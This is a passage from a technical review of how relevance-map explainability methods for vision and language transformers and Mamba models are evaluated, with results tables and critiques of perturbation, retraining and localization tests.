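There are no $\bar A$ factors when $j=i$. For example, if every $\bar B$ and $C$ is 1 and every $\bar A$ is 0.5, the third output is $0.25x_1+0.5x_2+x_3$, and the third row of the matrix begins 0.25, 0.5, 1. Mamba computes $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ from the tokens, so the weights change with the input, as attention weights do. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative and need not sum to one.

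Each channel has its own matrix, and Ali and colleagues average the matrices across channels. Vision Mamba, the version for images, reads the patches in both directions, so they add the matrices for the two directions. They can then apply rollout as before. Their class-specific method, Mamba-Attribution, multiplies the averaged matrix by the gradient of the block's output and sets negative products to zero. Transformer Attribution uses LRP scores instead of the matrix, but on Mamba the matrix gave better maps.

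They ran the 2021 tests on a small Vision Mamba and a small vision transformer, using relevance maps for the predicted class. The gap is again the negative AUC minus the positive AUC.

| Network and method | Negative AUC | Positive AUC | Gap | Pixel accuracy (%) | mAP (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, raw attention | 34.03 | 17.27 | 16.8 | 67.64 | 74.88 | 45.09 |
| Mamba, rollout | 41.86 | 18.81 | 23.1 | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
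| Mamba-Attribution | 39.63 | 16.62 | 23.0 | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
| Transformer, raw attention | 40.77 | 20.69 | 20.1 | 59.69 | 77.25 | 36.94 |
| Transformer, rollout | 43.53 | 20.59 | 22.9 | 66.84 | 80.34 | 47.85 |
| Transformer Attribution | 48.09 | 15.35 | 32.7 | 79.26 | 84.85 | 60.63 |

On the transformer, the gap between the positive and negative perturbation scores is almost ten points wider with the class-specific method than with rollout. On Mamba, the two methods have the same gap, because the class-specific method improves the positive score by 2.2 points and worsens the negative score by the same amount. Its pixel accuracy in the Mamba localization test is still 3.7 points higher than rollout's. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba-Attribution may need further adjustment.

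They also warn against using these scores to decide which of two networks is more explainable. The metrics compare methods on the same network, and the comparison with a transformer is meant to show that Mamba's maps are about as useful. The warning is sound because a network's accuracy and its tolerance of damaged images both affect the curves. But they don't follow it consistently, since they also describe Mamba's attention as "approaching and sometimes surpassing" the interpretability of transformers.

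Mamba has the lower AUC in five of the six comparisons between the networks, whether the most or least relevant patches are removed first. Ali and colleagues suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to blackened patches, and they suggest repeating the test with blurred ones. That sensitivity would lower the scores in both removal orders, but so would a relevance map that ranked a few decisive patches high and the rest of the object too low, so the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

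For text, they fine-tuned a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on IMDB and ran the activation and pruning tasks, again using an unknown-word marker. For comparison, they used BERT with Transformer Attribution. They report curves without summary scores, in separate graphs for the two networks, because the raw outputs have different scales and the networks respond differently to random changes in the text. They still judge Mamba-Attribution to be comparable to the transformer method and occasionally better. Given those differences, the curves are better evidence that Mamba-Attribution works on text than that it matches the transformer method.

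### Two retests of the Mamba maps

The 2024 matrix describes only the state-space part of a Mamba layer. The layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with a few earlier ones, an activation function, and a gate that scales the output. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, include all of these:

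$$H=W\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M$$

Here $M$ is the convolution written as a matrix, $Z$ holds the scaling from the activation function, $\hat\alpha$ is the old matrix, and $W$ holds the gate's values. They repeated the image tests with $H$ instead of $\hat\alpha$.

| Method on Vision Mamba | Gap, 2024 matrix | Gap, full matrix | Pixel accuracy (%), 2024 matrix | Pixel accuracy (%), full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
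| Raw attention | 16.8 | 34.4 | 67.64 | 67.66 |
| Rollout | 23.1 | 37.2 | 71.01 | 76.40 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 23.0 | 40.0 | 74.72 | 79.60 |

With the full matrix, even raw attention has a wider gap than Mamba-Attribution had before. The class-specific method now leads rollout by only 2.8 points, so most of the improvement comes from describing the layer more completely. Raw attention's gap doubles, while its pixel accuracy hardly changes. Its mAP rises from 74.88% to 80.00%, so the ranking improved, but thresholding seems to have hidden the improvement in the pixel accuracy.

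The retest also weakens the suspicion that blackened patches hurt Vision Mamba more than the transformer. Mamba-Attribution's negative AUC rises from 39.63 to 51.31, above the transformer's 48.09. Vision Mamba can evidently stay accurate with much of the image gone if the map preserves the right patches. The maps were therefore much of the reason for the low negative scores of 2024. Mamba may still be the more fragile network, but those scores are no longer good evidence for it.

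Zimerman and colleagues also removed components one at a time and measured localization. Pixel accuracy falls from 79.60% to 70.01% without the convolution and to 75.11% without the gate, while removing the activation function makes almost no difference. They observe that the convolution smooths the matrix. Smoother maps may cover objects better whether or not they are more faithful. The erasing test would have been a useful check, but the image ablation covers only localization.

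On ARC-E, a set of science questions, the full matrix improves activation from 0.915 to 0.934 and pruning from 1.765 to 1.588 for a Mamba language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The gains are similar for a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) ran another retest from outside the group, although three of the four had worked with Wolf on the 2022 paper. Their method, *MambaLRP*, extends that paper's approach to Mamba by treating the parts of each layer that depend on the input as constants. The gate needs a different correction. It multiplies two signals, which doubles the relevance, so they halve it.

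They measure the same gap between the two areas, but use the raw output for the predicted class instead of accuracy. On ImageNet with the small Vision Mamba, a random order scores −0.001, close to the expected zero. Rollout scores 2.43, the 2024 version of Mamba-Attribution 2.68, and MambaLRP 4.72. By this measure, the class-specific Mamba-Attribution does beat rollout, by about a tenth. Unlike accuracy, the raw output still reflects lost evidence after the label has changed, so the two versions of the test can disagree about the same maps.

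On text, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested three sizes of Mamba on four datasets. Mamba-Attribution beat rollout in 11 of the 12 combinations, and MambaLRP beat both in all 12. The researchers wrote their own text version of the 2024 methods because no code was available. For images they used the original code, but they chose MambaLRP's settings by trying eight combinations on the same ImageNet test. That choice hardly matters, since the worst of the eight still scored 4.20. It matters more that they compared MambaLRP with the 2024 matrix and not with the full one, which they cite. The full matrix might have scored much closer to MambaLRP.

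### Positional encoding and a split result

A transformer has no built-in way to represent the order of tokens, so it needs separate information about each token's position. Many networks add a position vector to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. When LRP reaches this sum, part of the relevance belongs to the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers discard that part. If the token contributes 3 to a value and the position contributes 1, a quarter of the relevance is lost. Their method assigns this relevance to the patch or word at that position. In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, position accounted for 9% to 22% of all relevance. Language models such as LLaMA apply positional information inside every attention layer, so the method collects the position's share layer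 by layer.

For text, Bakish and colleagues compared the method with AttnLRP, the 2024 LRP method that it extends. On IMDB with LLaMA-2 7B, the activation score rose from 0.779 to 0.796, and the squared error on the pruning task fell from 6.548 to 6.325. With the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, the pruning error rose slightly, from 4.030 to 4.082, although they report better scores than AttnLRP on every metric. The full method reduced another of Tiny-LLaMA's error scores by 39%. They report a 51.41% improvement, but according to their table that figure belongs to a variant that uses only the position's share.

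The image results are less uniform. Their preprint of June 2025, which later appeared at NeurIPS, gives these scores for DeiT on ImageNet:

| Size and label | Negative AUC, AttnLRP | Negative AUC, new method | Positive AUC, AttnLRP | Positive AUC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, predicted | 52.19 | 54.97 | 10.78 | 9.92 |
| Base, target | 47.52 | 50.17 | 8.03 | 9.24 |
| Small, predicted | 50.66 | 53.48 | 10.51 | 9.14 |
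| Small, target | 45.11 | 47.95 | 9.76 | 8.48 |
| Tiny, predicted | 43.83 | 50.13 | 2.80 | 3.58 |
| Tiny, target | 37.50 | 42.57 | 2.50 | 3.21 |

Negative perturbation improves in every row, by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class. Positive perturbation gets worse in three of the six rows, by at most 1.2 points, but the gap between the two areas still widens in every row, by 1.5 to 5.5 points.

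Switching from the predicted to the target class lowers all the negative scores here by about five to eight points. In 2021, the same switch slightly raised the scores of class-specific methods. Bakish and colleagues write that they measure the network's score against the predicted or the target class. The predicted run therefore seems to measure how often the network keeps its original answer, a rate that starts at 100%, and the target run how often the network is right. If so, comparing the two runs no longer shows whether a method is class-specific.

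One map can score better than another under negative perturbation but worse under positive perturbation. Suppose an image has ten patches, patches 1 to 4 show a bird, and the network recognises the bird as long as patch 1, the beak, and at least one of patches 2, 3 and 4 remain visible. A selective map ranks patch 1 first, then the six background patches, then patches 2, 3 and 4. A broad map ranks patches 2, 3 and 4 first, then patch 1, then the background.

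| Map | Positive perturbation: network fails at removal | Negative perturbation: network fails at removal |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 1 | 3 |
| Broad | 3 | 7 |

The selective map scores better on positive perturbation, where early failure is better, because it ranks the indispensable patch first. It scores worse on negative perturbation because it ranks the rest of the bird below the background, so the rest of the bird is removed first. To do well on both tests, a map must give its highest rank to something the network cannot do without and also keep enough of the image for the network to succeed as low-ranked patches are removed.

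The DeiT maps differ in a similar way. Bakish and colleagues observe that AttnLRP concentrates on a few patches, such as a bird's beak, while the relevance assigned to position spreads over the whole object. As this spread would suggest, adding the positional relevance helps negative perturbation more reliably than positive. It also improves localization slightly, raising pixel accuracy on the small DeiT from 72.11% to 73.06%. Transformer Attribution reached 79.26% on a network of the same type and size in the 2024 Mamba paper, though the two papers may have thresholded their maps differently.

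These results do not explain why the broader maps do better. The maps may capture how the network actually uses position, or they may benefit only from being less concentrated. Blurring AttnLRP's maps and running the same tests would help separate the two explanations, because blurring spreads relevance over neighbouring patches without adding information about position.

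## Objections to the tests and the replies, 2018 to 2026

A network may mislabel a half-erased photograph because the pixels it relied on are gone, or because it never learned to handle photographs with missing regions. Reading the accuracy curve as a measure of faithfulness assumes the first explanation. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that nobody can distinguish the two explanations without retraining, because machine learning assumes that test inputs resemble the training data. Researchers call a mismatch between test and training data distribution shift.

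Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50, which labels 76.68% of intact ImageNet test images correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the same network got 0.5% right. A new ResNet-50, trained on images damaged in the same way, got 63.53% right. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to label the images, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

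Wolf's group knew of the difficulty. Nam and colleagues conceded in 2019 that distorted colours and shapes can themselves disrupt a network, and Ali and colleagues suspected in 2024 that Mamba was sensitive to blackened patches. But the group's protocol uses the original network without retraining it. The main text of the 2021 paper on vision transformers reports no retraining, although Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, list that paper among those that adopted the retraining test.

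### Training again on the erased images

In the ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", the experimenter trains a network and computes a relevance map for every training and test image. They replace the 10% of pixels ranked most relevant in each image with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the damaged training set, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set. They repeat this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five networks at each level to average out random variation. As in positive perturbation, a good map makes accuracy fall fast.

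Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They included two controls that do not use the network: a random order and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy (%), lower is better |
|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 |
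| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

The three basic methods do worse than both controls, although all three seem to work when the network is not retrained. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, does not help. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both beat the random order by more than 50 points.

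To check ROAR itself, Hooker and colleagues built artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 16 features, and feature number $i$ has the value

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, while $\eta$ and $\epsilon_i$ are noise. Only $a_1$ to $a_4$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining it held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

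The example also shows a weakness in ROAR. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, so the best linear model uses the twelve "uninformative" ones to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Without the twelve, the subtraction fails, and the original model's quick fall in accuracy correctly reflects its reliance on them. A retrained model can do without them because the four remaining features are enough to cancel most of the noise.

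ROAR therefore measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original.

The result is harder to interpret when accuracy stays the same after removal and retraining. Suppose a bus shows its route number on the front and on the side, and the network uses only the front number. A faithful map marks the front, but once that number is removed, a retrained network can learn to use the side number, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall sharply once both numbers are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal. But a faithful map may rank the unused number near the bottom, so accuracy may not fall until most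 of the image has been removed.

The number of training runs is another obstacle. Wolf's protocol requires none, but training five networks at each of five levels takes 25 runs per method, or 450 on ImageNet for the 18 methods that Hooker and colleagues evaluated.

### Holes that reveal the label

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, the experimenter erases it, and the retrained network gets the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the test gives the good map a bad score.

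Rong and colleagues describe the problem in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $x'$ is the image after filling, $C$ is the class and $M$ is the mask, the pattern of removed pixels. The left side governs the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The experimenter wants to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the surviving pixels. The second term is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero when the mask can be identified from the filled image, as with a fixed fill colour.

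The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on full images.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), is a less conspicuous fill. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations for their values are solved together. With this fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight attribution methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 for positive perturbation and 0.94 for negative, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the fill was a fixed colour. They therefore drop retraining, which cuts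 the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

The main problem for Wolf's protocol is the choice of fill, not this leak, because a network that isn't retrained cannot learn to use the shape of the removed regions. When Rong and colleagues used a fixed colour without retraining, the rankings from positive and negative perturbation had a correlation of just 0.01. The new fill raised it to 0.58. In the 2021 results from Wolf's group on ViT, the two rankings of six methods agree much better, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Those six methods also differ far more in quality than the eight that Rong and colleagues compared, which were all variants of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop.

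Others have changed the fill. Brocki, Binda and Chung's *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) replaces pixels with a strong blur to limit artefacts and scores methods by the gap between the two orders. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes ROAD on ImageNet as a check against leakage.

### Scattered and compact masks

Distribution shift affects all methods equally only if their maps produce the same kind of damage. A defender of the 2021 protocol could reply that every method is tested on the same network with the same fill, but the damage also depends on which pixels are erased. Erasing a random 10% of the pixels damages practically all of ViT-Base's 196 patches, while erasing 10% of the image in whole patches leaves about 176 intact.

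Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) report a result consistent with this in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They gave every pixel a random relevance and ran the usual erasing tests on three vision transformers. The random maps did about as well as established methods and beat some of them, including Transformer Attribution, on some measures. Integrated Gradients, which also scores individual pixels, came first on all three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first and last on the one that removes the least relevant first. If scattered damage is especially disruptive, a scattered map should make accuracy collapse in either order, but a collapse counts as a good result only when the most relevant pixels are removed first.

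This objection is serious for the positive score alone, but weaker for the gap between the two orders. Random maps have an expected gap of zero, and Transformer Attribution's was 37 points in 2021. Scattered maps may still be at a disadvantage, because two curves that both fall early can't differ by much. This problem is smaller in the group's ViT comparison than in its earlier tests on convolutional networks, because most of the ViT maps share a grid of patches.

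Retraining does not solve this. Using photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues erased either random pixels or a single random rectangle from each image and then retrained the network. With half of each image erased, accuracy was 70.99% for the pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. Neither mask contains any information about the network, yet the rectangle counts as a far better explanation under ROAR because it lowers accuracy more.

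They then took existing relevance maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the highest one nearby. Both operations use only the map, so they can't add information about how the network works. The table shows how often the altered map scored better than the original across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

| Test | Blurred map better | Highest-nearby map better |
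|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Among unaltered maps, a linear fit on smoothness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad succeeded, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both were removing whole objects. When they kept only the top 10% of ImageNet pixels and retrained, SmoothGrad-Squared reached 63.25% accuracy, no better than the 63.60% for a random 10%.

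Bias may not explain all of the improvement from blurring. A noisy map can contain information that its ranking reflects poorly, and averaging neighbouring values may give a better estimate of how much a region matters. The random rectangle is clearer evidence of bias because it has no such information to recover. Song and colleagues recommend reporting maps' smoothness alongside their scores and do not ask researchers to abandon either test. They studied only the removal of the most relevant pixels, so their results don't settle whether smoothness explains the gains that Bakish and colleagues reported for broader maps. Those gains were most consistent in negative perturbation.

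### Erasing one region at a time

Wu and colleagues reduce the shift by erasing less of the image. They split the pixels into ten equal groups by relevance and replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the other nine intact. This also lets them use the size of the relevance scores, which ordinary erasing tests don't use. Their measure, SaCo, compares every pair of groups. If replacing the more relevant group lowers the network's confidence at least as much as replacing the other, the difference in relevance counts as a reward. Otherwise it counts as a penalty.

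Take three groups with relevance 5, 3 and 2 that lower confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group beats both others, which earns rewards of 2 and 3. The second should have mattered more than the third but did not, which costs 1. SaCo divides the total of 4 by the 6 points at stake and gives 0.67. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one is expected to score 0. These are results on ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers:

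| Method | SaCo, 10 groups | SaCo, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified method of 2021 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| LRP method of 2022 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The group's two methods from 2021 score highest with ten groups of pixels, so their lead does not depend on erasing most of the image. With 20 groups, ATTCAT, another transformer method that computes scores for tokens, scores higher than Transformer Attribution and almost as high as the simplified method. Surprisingly, the group's 2022 LRP method, which won every comparison on text and graphs, is close to random on images. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. SaCo also still has part of the original problem, because the network has not trained on images with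 a tenth of their pixels missing.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tune the network on images with one random patch missing, so that the altered images in the test resemble those it was trained on. They leave half the training images intact so that the network is still trained on whole images too. They then delete one patch at a time, record how far the score for the true class drops, and compute the rank correlation between those drops and the relevance in each patch. The position of the missing patch in training is random, so it carries no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method.

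Their accuracy figures roughly show how much the shift matters when a single patch is missing. Deleting the most damaging patches lowered ViT-Base from 81.43% to 57.92%. The fine-tuned network got 64.55% on the same test, recovering 6.6 of the 23.5 points lost. VGG-16 recovered 9.9 of 35.2 points. Some of the recovery may come from networks learning to use other parts of the image, so these figures may overstate the shift. Even so, both recoveries are far smaller than the 63 points that retraining recovered after Hooker and colleagues erased 90% of the pixels. However, small erasures miss the effects of combinations. If a network needs only one of a dog's eyes, deleting either one changes little, so both look unimportant.

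None of these removal tests can reliably detect when a method wrongly gives positive relevance to the background or to objects of other classes. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, point out that the group's simplified method does this. As long as those scores are lower than the object's, positive perturbation still removes the object first and doesn't reveal the error. They joined 5,000 ImageNet pictures to pictures of zebras and compared the simplified method with a version that keeps negative gradients. The positive perturbation curves were very similar. In negative perturbation, the new version did clearly better because it gave the zebra negative scores, and masking the zebra first even raised accuracy.

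Running the perturbation test in both orders can catch wrongly positive scores only when they change the ranking. SaCo can also miss errors that leave the ranking intact, because adding the same amount to every pixel's score doesn't change the differences between groups of equal size.

### When the network uses the background

The localization test erases nothing, so distribution shift does not affect it. Its weakness is that it assumes the network used the object. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues warn in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2024) that an object's outline may leave out crucial evidence and so fail as an explanation.

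Wolf's group supplied some of the best evidence that localization scores can penalize faithful maps. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) observe that image classifiers often rely mostly on the background. In their examples, one network misclassifies a lemon as a golf ball because of the grass behind it, and another misclassifies a bus as a snowplow because of the snow. A faithful map of either decision would mark the grass or the snow and get a poor localization score, while a map that always traced the object would score well and hide the network's reliance on the background.

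Wolf's group used relevance maps to correct the networks. With 1,500 images in which the object was outlined, they fine-tuned each network to put less relevance on the background and more on the object, while a third term in the training objective kept it confident in its existing predictions. ViT-Base's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.3% on ImageNet but rose from 35.1% to 42.2% on ObjectNet, whose photographs vary in background and viewpoint. Changing the maps changed the network's behaviour in the expected direction, which is better evidence that the maps reflect something real than a high localization score would be.

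The same fine-tuning raised ViT-Base's pixel accuracy on ImageNet-Segmentation from 76.3% to 82.1% without any change to the attribution method. This 5.8-point increase is almost as large as Transformer Attribution's lead over rollout in 2021. Across the seven networks that Chefer and colleagues tested, pixel accuracy before fine-tuning ranged from 65.2% to 79.0%, again with one attribution method. They also report that without the third term, the maps come to resemble the outlines but classification accuracy falls sharply, so a network can produce well-localized maps even when it no longer classifies well.

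A fairer test requires the experimenter to know what the network should use. One option is to use a network with a backdoor, a planted link between a trigger and a label. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests maps on such networks.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) test relevance maps on subject-verb agreement instead. Their network chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", and the map should mark the subject, "keys". They took about 29,000 examples from natural text and kept only those the network got right. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

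| Method | BERT-base (%) | GPT-2 small (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP method of 2022 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient × Input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random order | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The 2022 method does far better than chance on all three networks, which it did not do in the image test by Wu and colleagues. Gradient × Input did well on film reviews in 2022 but is no better than chance on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues left out Transformer Attribution's version of LRP because it needs an added normalization step to keep total relevance constant and because earlier work had found it numerically unstable.

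They also tested the signs of the scores, requiring positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance everywhere else. Most methods did worse than chance. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the requirement rather than the methods. This complicates the objection by Cui and colleagues, because positive relevance outside the expected region is not always an error. Even the subject is only strongly presumed to be the right answer. It determines the correct verb, but a network can also get the verb right by relying on another plural noun nearby, and a faithful map would then mark that noun and be scored as wrong.
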